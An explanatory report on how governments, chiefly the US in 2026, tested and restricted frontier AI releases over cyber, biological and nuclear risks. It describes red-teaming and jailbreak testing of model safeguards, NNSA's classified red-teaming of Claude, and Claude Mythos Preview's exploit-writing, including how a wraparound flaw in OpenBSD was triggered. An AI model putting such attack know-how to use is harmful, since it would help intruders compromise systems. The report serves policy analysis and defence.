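# Government safety concerns behind frontier AI release decisions: what is public and what is withheld

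## How governments test frontier models and what they keep secret

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Until recently, these companies decided largely on their own when to release a new model to the public. In 2026 governments began to take part in these decisions, and the United States went furthest. Its officials tested models before release, pressed companies in private, and in June cut off foreign users' access to two models. Their stated reason was usually that a model might help someone break into computer systems or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Much of the evidence for these claims is not public, only partly because of official secrecy.

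### What a release decision is

Companies release models in stages, each to a wider group. A company first uses a new model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company post of November 2026, lists the stages as research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own protections. The first outside users may be trusted partners, organisations allowed to use a restricted model before, or instead of, the public. Paying customers come next, using the model through a chat product or their own software while it runs on the company's machines. In the widest release, the company publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download them.

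That last step differs in kind from the others because the company loses control over downloaded copies of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do while it hosts a model itself: monitor use, limit it, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards (the refusals, filters and account checks that keep users from dangerous abilities), or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and whoever holds the copy can remove the safeguards. The same paper says any restriction must be weighed against the benefits of open weights, such as private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few firms. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a middle course, staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually and watches uptake at each step.

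For a government, hosted and open-weight models differ mostly in when it can act. It can act on a hosted model at any point and reverse the decision later, but it can act on an open-weight model only before the weights are released.

### How a government can influence the decision

Voluntary testing is the mildest route. In the United States, the work falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not give CAISI the power to stop a release. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary channel, for models whose cyber abilities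 pass a classified threshold. Both channels are weak because developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order's voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer does not join.

CAISI is also a somewhat fragile institution. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), a commentary that argues for a stronger agency with a basis in statute, puts its staff at roughly 30 in July 2026. By November the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

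Officials can also go beyond testing and ask a company to delay a model or limit who can use it. The company is formally free to refuse, but it may feel pressure to agree because it wants government contracts or fears harsher measures. These requests can leave almost no public record.

Export controls are legally binding. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before supplying controlled technology to foreigners. It can impose this requirement on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending a private "is-informed" letter. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign person receives the technology inside the United States. A June 12, 2026 directive issued under export-control powers took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Rasser notes that it is unsettled whether export-control rules apply when a foreigner queries a model on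 an American server.

In March 2026, Rasser recounts, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company had tried to restrict how its models could be used. Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's chief, announced that the department would stop dealing with any firm that used Anthropic's models. The ban put financial pressure on Anthropic but did not stop it from releasing models. Because the dispute was over terms of use, the ban is poor evidence that anyone in government thought the models were dangerous.

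Finally, legislatures can pass laws, though those in force mostly require disclosure. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis from Tsinghua University, gives California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act as the main examples, and observes that governments have largely enforced transparency and left technical measures to companies. A licensing law would go much further. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare licensing to the way US regulators certify aircraft and approve drugs, and argue that federal agencies would need new legislation from Congress to run a licensing system. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026.

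### Thresholds, and two kinds of test

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards, review or restricted release are meant to begin. Companies adopted the idea first, and many have published safety policies since a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang describes these policies as nested if-then commitments, in which a company takes measures it specified beforehand if a model's tested ability in some field crosses a threshold. A model that crosses a lower threshold might be restricted to verified users, and one that crosses a higher threshold might not be released publicly, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos because of its cyber abilities. Nearly all of these policies set thresholds for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

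OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, gives an example of such a threshold. The company had concluded that its Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing every stage. Outsiders can question that definition, for example by asking how many systems count as "many", but they can't question the threshold under Executive Order 14409 in the same way because it is classified. A weakness of company thresholds is that the company can change them. The Decoder reported that, in an earlier revision of its policy, OpenAI kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise.

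Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure whether a model is capable enough to cross a threshold. CAISI also tests the safeguards themselves. In these tests, it takes the product as customers will get it and tries to find a jailbreak, a way of getting help that the safeguards are meant to block. NIST credits CAISI's research and evaluations, in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

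Tests of a model's abilities and tests of its safeguards measure different things. A model may have dangerous abilities but safeguards that hold, or weak safeguards but little dangerous ability. News of a jailbreak is therefore not enough to justify restricting a model, because it doesn't show how dangerous the unlocked help was. A company can often patch a jailbreak and keep offering the model, but the underlying ability remains. For open-weight models, the test of ability is nearly all that matters, since users can remove the safeguards.

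Both kinds of test have the same limit. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A tester who finds nothing may not have tried hard enough. An official can therefore nearly always say truthfully that a risk has not been ruled out, so that statement alone should not carry much weight.

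### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available models and tools. A hardware shop that starts selling crowbars adds little risk of burglary if three other shops in town already sell them, even though crowbars are useful to burglars. It would add much more by selling a key that opens every front door in town.

It is difficult to judge how much a model release adds to existing capabilities because the answer depends on what the release is compared with. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, it tested the model on hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. According to Zhang, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. gpt-oss therefore added little to what people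 could already download for free, though it added a lot compared with a world where such models were kept on company servers. OpenAI's report concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

Whether a restriction is justified also depends on the attacker and the date. Help that greatly improves a novice's chances may be useless to a state laboratory, and Zhang's main complaint is that developers often don't say which attackers they have in mind. Zhang also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. On that estimate, a restriction justified in June could stop being justified by the following spring, once open models catch up.

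NIST has acknowledged that many evaluations lack relevant human or other non-AI baselines, without which they can't measure how much AI access changes what people can do. This difference is called "uplift", and guidance on measuring it exists only as a draft. NIST opened the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on November 24, 2026, after all of the summer's American restrictions, and comments are due in February 2027. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the term NIST now uses in place of AI.)

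### Four kinds of non-disclosure

When evidence for a restriction is missing, it can be missing in four quite different ways.

Some of the withheld information is classified, which means that officials have formally marked it as secret under national-security rules and the law restricts its disclosure. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified by design, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments.

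Other material is unclassified, but the government has not published it. The most likely example is the voluntary testing framework that the White House said on August 3, 2026 it had finalised. The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and the text was still unreleased in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Congressional Research Service's summary of the order applies the word "classified" to the benchmark, not the framework. The distinction matters because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, exempts properly classified material. An official who wants to withhold an unclassified record must find another exemption.

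CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Yet it had stopped publishing its research by early November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The draft on uplift did come out two weeks later, and NIST lists evaluations from earlier in the year of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Outsiders would most want results for the American models that the government has tested before release, but CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

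A third body of evidence is confidential to a company. It includes how a model is built, what data went into it, and what the company's own testers found when they attacked it. Government reviewers may see some of this but not be free to repeat it. Companies can usually publish this evidence, and they do publish a fair amount, but they choose what to include.

Some information is unavailable because nobody ever established it. Rasser writes that it remains unclear whether any third party validated the jailbreak that set off the June case. If nobody did, there is no third-party finding for a leak or lawsuit to reveal.

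Outsiders can't tell the four apart. A spokesman who declines to comment may be protecting a classified finding or hiding the lack of one, and readers tend to assume whichever fits their view of the government.

### Why keep results secret, and what it costs

Governments have decent reasons for secrecy. A test loses its value once its questions are known, because they end up in training data and the next model scores well from memory. NIST's July 2026 evaluation platform therefore grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Similarly, if a threshold is public, a developer could tune a model to score just under it.

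Published results can also help attackers. Mark and Scher recall that during the Second World War, physicists in the Allied countries chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. An AI evaluation may contain similarly sensitive details, such as a working jailbreak or an unpatched flaw. This argument supports withholding those details, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the name of the test, the general kind of danger, or the rules officials use to decide.

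The remaining reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets. Companies will share less with a government if they expect competitors to see the information, and under a voluntary scheme they can stop sharing altogether.

The first risk of secrecy is inaccurate decisions. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. It also objects that, without published criteria for trusted partners, nobody can check whether the right organisations get early access. Secrecy also makes favouritism as hard to disprove as to detect, which should worry an administration that has acted in good faith. Companies, meanwhile, cannot plan around a standard that is hidden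 from them.

### Four questions about proportionality

Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union, among others, judge many restrictions on rights by whether they are proportionate. The details vary, but the test essentially consists of four questions that suit AI releases well, even where no court has to ask them.

The first question is whether the restriction serves a real and legitimate purpose. Preventing attacks on hospitals or power grids clearly qualifies, but punishing a company for its politics does not.

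The next question is whether the restriction would reduce the danger. That depends mostly on the model's marginal risk, since restricting one model achieves little if an attacker can download another that is nearly as good.

A government action is necessary only if a milder one would not have worked. Rasser proposes a scale of remedies. For a narrow jailbreak, the government would require a patch and monitoring. Moderate help to wrongdoers would call for narrower access and closer logging. A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass would justify temporary restrictions. Emergency orders would be reserved for acute threats to national security. The exact steps are open to dispute, but placing a case on any such scale requires test results for both the model's abilities and its safeguards.

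The last question is whether the harm prevented outweighs what is lost. The losses include business and, in cybersecurity, protection, because a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for the people who patch them. Zhang cites early polling of experts which suggests that attackers may have the advantage for now. That would favour some caution, though it hardly settles any particular case.

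To apply these questions to a real restriction, an outsider needs to know what danger officials described, what public evidence supports their claim, and what information is missing. Each of the 2026 cases can be described under those three headings. As far as the record allows, the missing information can be sorted into what is classified, what the government withheld without classifying it, what a company kept private, and what nobody found out.

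## Biological and nuclear risks

Nuclear weapons were the first subject on which the US government used classified information to test AI. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing one of Anthropic's Claude models to see whether it would reveal dangerous information. Six months later President Joe Biden signed a memorandum that extended classified testing to other dangers and agencies. President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. The results of the nuclear tests remain almost entirely secret. Much more is public about biological risks, mostly because companies and independent researchers published it.

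### What the 2024 memorandum assigned

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, divided voluntary testing of AI models among government agencies. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, would lead unclassified testing before release and be the companies' main contact. Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields.

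| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency | Classified testing ready by February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, through NNSA | Energy Department, through NNSA | Testing ready by February 2025, first evaluations by April |
| Biological and chemical | AI Safety Institute | Energy Department, after planning with Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Plan by May 2025, pilot project by July |

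The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. NNSA was to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more of its abilities. Each year the Energy Department was to send the president a summary of its findings, a recommendation on whether anything needed fixing, and a statement on whether its methods were adequate. The AI Safety Institute was to send the president a similar report. The testing provisions did not require anyone to publish either report.

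Classified biological testing was at an earlier stage, and the agencies first had to write a plan for it. The plan had to cover, among other things, how to keep tests from being "misconstrued as offensive capability development". Testers might have to follow a model's advice part of the way to learn whether it can help make a biological weapon, and other countries could mistake that for a weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention forbids.

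If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the AI Safety Institute would tell the developer and recommend remedies. The memorandum gave the institute no power to block the release.

NSM-25 also had a classified annex, whose existence was never secret. White House official Maher Bitar said in June 2024 that part of the document would stay classified, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The public text describes the annex only as covering further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. That description doesn't reveal whether the annex contained any standard for judging a commercial model.

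### What survives in 2026

Every deadline in the table fell after Trump took office on January 20, 2025, so the work passed to an administration that had not designed it. On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors.

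The new memorandum does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical testing. It calls for standard methods of testing AI, but mainly so that the government can rely on the systems it uses. Under the memorandum, a new classified annex was due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. That annex might assign nuclear or biological testing to someone, but outsiders have no way to tell.

Rescinding NSM-25 did not necessarily end the testing. NNSA began testing Claude before the memorandum existed, by agreement with Anthropic, and CAISI still leads unclassified evaluations. But there is no longer a public instruction specifying which agency must test for nuclear or biological dangers, by when, and to whom it must report. Executive Order 14409 does not fill this gap because, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), it covers only cyber capabilities.

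### Testing Claude on nuclear secrets

An AI company can't write a good test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge by itself. US law treats much information about weapon design as "restricted data", which only people with clearance may see. Anthropic's staff could ask Claude a question about weapon design, but they would not know whether the answer was right. Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) would know, but confirming a correct answer to someone without clearance would reveal a secret.

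According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they tried to make it misbehave, in a top-secret computing environment. Anthropic believed no frontier model had been tested in such an environment before. A pilot programme running to February 2025 let NNSA do the same with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains what came next but gives no results from the red-teaming, so outsiders don't know how much either model could have helped a weapons programme. Anthropic did publish information about a safeguard, a classifier that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones.

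Neither side could show the other everything it had. NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They built the classifier in stages:

1. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
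2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Using example prompts from NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on the prompts, and NNSA checked whether its scores matched the right labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

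In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These results are good, but the test was too small to rule out a significant false-alarm rate. If all the errors were missed harmful prompts, about 73% of the 300 test prompts were harmful, leaving only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could still flag none of those 80. In real use harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, and even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless nuclear conversations. Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to adjust the classifier.

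The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, though an experienced weapons scientist might disguise a question better than they did.

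In 2026, the Trump administration told every US agency to stop using Anthropic's products, O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, wrote that the order might affect the joint nuclear work. Anthropic runs the classifier on its own systems and could keep running it alone, but it would need the government's help to update the list of warning signs from classified knowledge or to have a new model tested against that knowledge.

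### How testers judge biological ability

Biology is different because most of the relevant science is in open journals, so a company can hire biologists and test a model without access to government secrets.

The cheapest method is a knowledge test. Experts write questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and compare the model's score with human specialists' scores. Frontier models now beat experts on several such tests. But the questions are written in expert language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

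Companies also use red-teaming, in which specialists question the model at length and judge how useful its help would be. A good specialist can find dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss. The result still depends on the specialists' opinions, and they can correct errors in the model's answers that would stop a beginner.

A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use an AI model and others to use only the internet, then compare how well they do. Because asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, researchers substitute written plans, computer exercises or harmless laboratory work.

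*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is a computer-based study. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Studies like this can show what people can work out at a desk, but not whether they could do lab work such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

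### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on this question. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without help from anyone else. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters can't explain the results.

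The participants worked with a harmless virus and attempted five tasks that together imitate the steps of making a virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further through the procedures, with a higher share of people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

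The main result is weak evidence of safety because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a typical task about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

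The records suggest why the models helped so little. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for the hardest part of the work. Forty percent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to it, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

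Hong and colleagues warn against reading the trial as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project. Newer models and tools may also make fewer of the errors that hindered participants. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists in two months. It is much weaker evidence about the models of June 2026, and it did not test trained scientists.

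### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic publishes the most detailed thresholds in this field. CB-1 applies to a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 applies to a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

The company has placed its recent models between the two, with varying confidence. To test Claude Mythos Preview, it asked people to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, expert graders found no plan that both drew heavily on the model's help and could credibly be carried out. The model overcomplicated designs and was poor at distinguishing workable plans from unworkable ones.

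Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the safety report released with the model, puts it below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also put Opus 5 above CB-1 but below CB-2, and reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic has handled doubt differently at different thresholds. In 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections, called ASL-3, while still unsure whether the model needed them. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* recalls that decision and argues that gaps in measurement now push the company towards finding that CB-2 has not been crossed. The objection has some force, since nobody has a good test of whether a model can replace a world-class expert. But the article also notes that Anthropic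 applied protections for both thresholds anyway, so the CB-2 finding may have mattered less in practice than it appears to.

An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, raises the related concern that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of appeared in the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8. Human trials are slow and expensive, and a company that releases models every few months will be tempted to rely on old ones.

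*RSP Evaluations*, another third-party summary, explains that in February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy to put less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This may be more honest, given how uncertain the tests are, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken its own rule.

These judgments affect what users can get from a model but do not stop its release. Anthropic offered the public a version of Mythos 5 called Fable 5. When Fable 5's filters detect a worrying biological query, they pass the user to the older Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards too and gave direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it had vetted.

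In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped several kinds of malicious use, including research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the users were scientists. If Anthropic read their intentions correctly, a trial of beginners would have missed the people who mattered most in this case. That reading is far from certain, because legitimate and dangerous biology can look alike, and Anthropic said only that the work "could support" weapons development.

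### What stays secret, and why

Most of the secret information in testing AI models for nuclear risks belongs to the government. NNSA has not published its questions, Claude's answers or the cases where Claude's safeguards failed. It has strong reason not to, because a list of correct answers would itself be a guide to weapon design, and an attacker could use a list of failures to choose what to ask. It is less obvious why officials could not publish a one-sentence verdict on each model, such as whether it added anything significant to what an attacker could find in a library.

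Companies hold much of the unpublished material on biological risks. They withhold test questions and detailed protocols to keep the tests valid and to avoid helping attackers. Details of a model's failures are also sensitive. If testers report that a model solved every step of a process except one, a would-be attacker learns which step needs a human expert.

Still, Hong and colleagues published their tasks, success criteria and results in detail. They chose a harmless virus, and an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks before authorising publication. Government testers could use the same approach for at least part of their work. Without similar detail, readers have to trust a company's claim that its graders were strict and its participants tried hard.

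### No public restriction on biological or nuclear grounds

No government is publicly known to have restricted the release of a frontier model because of biological or nuclear risks. The closest case is the US directive of June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government cited unspecified national security concerns. These could in principle include biological risks, but the public argument over the directive was about software flaws and hacking, as the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) shows.

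This is a little surprising, since officials began classified testing of AI models for nuclear risks two years before the summer of 2026. They may have found nothing alarming, or they may have raised concerns privately and companies fixed the problems, as the nuclear classifier suggests could happen. It may also matter that hacking can be demonstrated on a computer in an afternoon, whereas showing that a model helps people make a pathogen takes months in a laboratory, and the results are still open to dispute. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

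For now, the visible limits on the biological help AI models give come mainly from companies, which write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what to do about the results. European law goes somewhat further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report these risks. Their methods and baselines differ so much that regulators have trouble comparing companies' findings. GovAI also warns that the versions of models that trusted partners use have received less attention in evaluations.

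## Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber threshold

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not offer to the public. The company had found that the model could discover flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, often with no human help after the first instruction. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic presented the restricted release as its own decision. After the announcement, hacking became officials' main worry about new models.

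### What Anthropic announced

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could misuse. An exploit is the code or input that misuses it, for instance to take control of a computer. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists. Most of the later argument about Mythos Preview depends on the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them.

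On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's researchers published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Engineers with no security training had asked it overnight for a way to take over a machine remotely and woken up to a complete, working exploit. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, rather than from training specifically for this, so other companies' models would probably acquire it too.

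The most quoted figure comes from a test in which Anthropic asked its models to write exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. The older Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners that would get the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, committed up to $100 million in free use, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were to search their own products and open-source code for flaws and fix what they found.

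According to a May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In October Anthropic moved the project's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify.

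### What outsiders could check

In April, outsiders could check very little. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld their details. It described a few of the flaws that maintainers had patched.

One flaw Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had been there for 27 years and let anyone able to connect to a machine crash it. When two computers exchange data, OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in what the other side has acknowledged receiving. The code checked where an acknowledged range ended but not where it started. A crash seemed to require a starting point that was both below one value and above a higher one. But these numbers wrap around, like a car's odometer, so a starting point about two billion away passed both checks. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave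 a stranger full control of any server running a common file-sharing service.

Specialists can verify these cases for themselves, but a handful of examples can't establish a claim about thousands. For the rest, Anthropic reported reviews of samples. As of April, its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. By May, security firms working with Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed a larger sample of 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating, which still left 1,094 confirmed serious flaws.

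The 181 Firefox exploits would not have worked unmodified against an ordinary user, because the test imitated one part of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. They also did not exploit 181 different flaws. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile reading of Anthropic's safety report, points out that the test consisted of 250 runs, five for each of fifty categories of crash. The blog mocks this as tiny compared with the work of a fuzzer, a tool that throws huge numbers of random inputs at a program. That comparison is unfair, because a fuzzer looks for crashes and Mythos Preview had to turn crashes into attacks. The increase from two successes to 181 on the same task is still hard to dismiss.

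### How testers measure cyber ability

The simplest tests are isolated challenges called capture-the-flag tasks. A tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a system with a known weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring is automatic, and testers can compare models over several years. But each task covers a narrow skill and was built to be solvable. Strong models also get similarly high scores. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview completed over 85% of the UK government's "apprentice" tasks, roughly level with several models already on the market.

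A harder test is to look for unknown flaws in real software. Anthropic put each program in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs. A final copy reviewed each report. The model can't remember a flaw that nobody has described. However, nobody knows how many flaws exist, so there is no percentage score, and the number found rises with the money spent. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand that together cost just under $20,000.

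Tests of exploit writing start one step later and give the model a known flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe two that appeared after the April announcement:

- ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. It gives credit for 16 separate steps towards full control, and a program checks each one. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model managed it even once with the same tools, though one did so twice with proprietary ones.
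- ExploitGym uses 898 patched flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 by the intended route, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

University researchers led the work on both tests, but Anthropic ran its own models on them. The ExploitBench team then verified the results and transcripts. ExploitBench left V8's main defence on, whereas these ExploitGym results came from runs with several defences off. Neither test required the model to find the flaw, break into an organisation's network or avoid detection.

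Cyber ranges come closest to a real attack. A range is a simulated network of many machines that the model must move through step by step, for example by stealing a password on one machine and using it to enter the next. This tests whether the model can follow a long plan, which it may fail to do even if it has every separate skill. Usually, no one is defending the simulated network. On a company's network, monitoring software might raise an alarm at the third step and a security team might disconnect the machine.

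Anthropic's own work gives one indication of how much defences matter. Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, that an attacker could reach over a network. After several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. In nearly a dozen cases, however, it gained complete control from an ordinary account already on the machine by combining two, three or four flaws. That would be very useful to an intruder, but they would first have to steal an employee's login.

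### The UK evaluation

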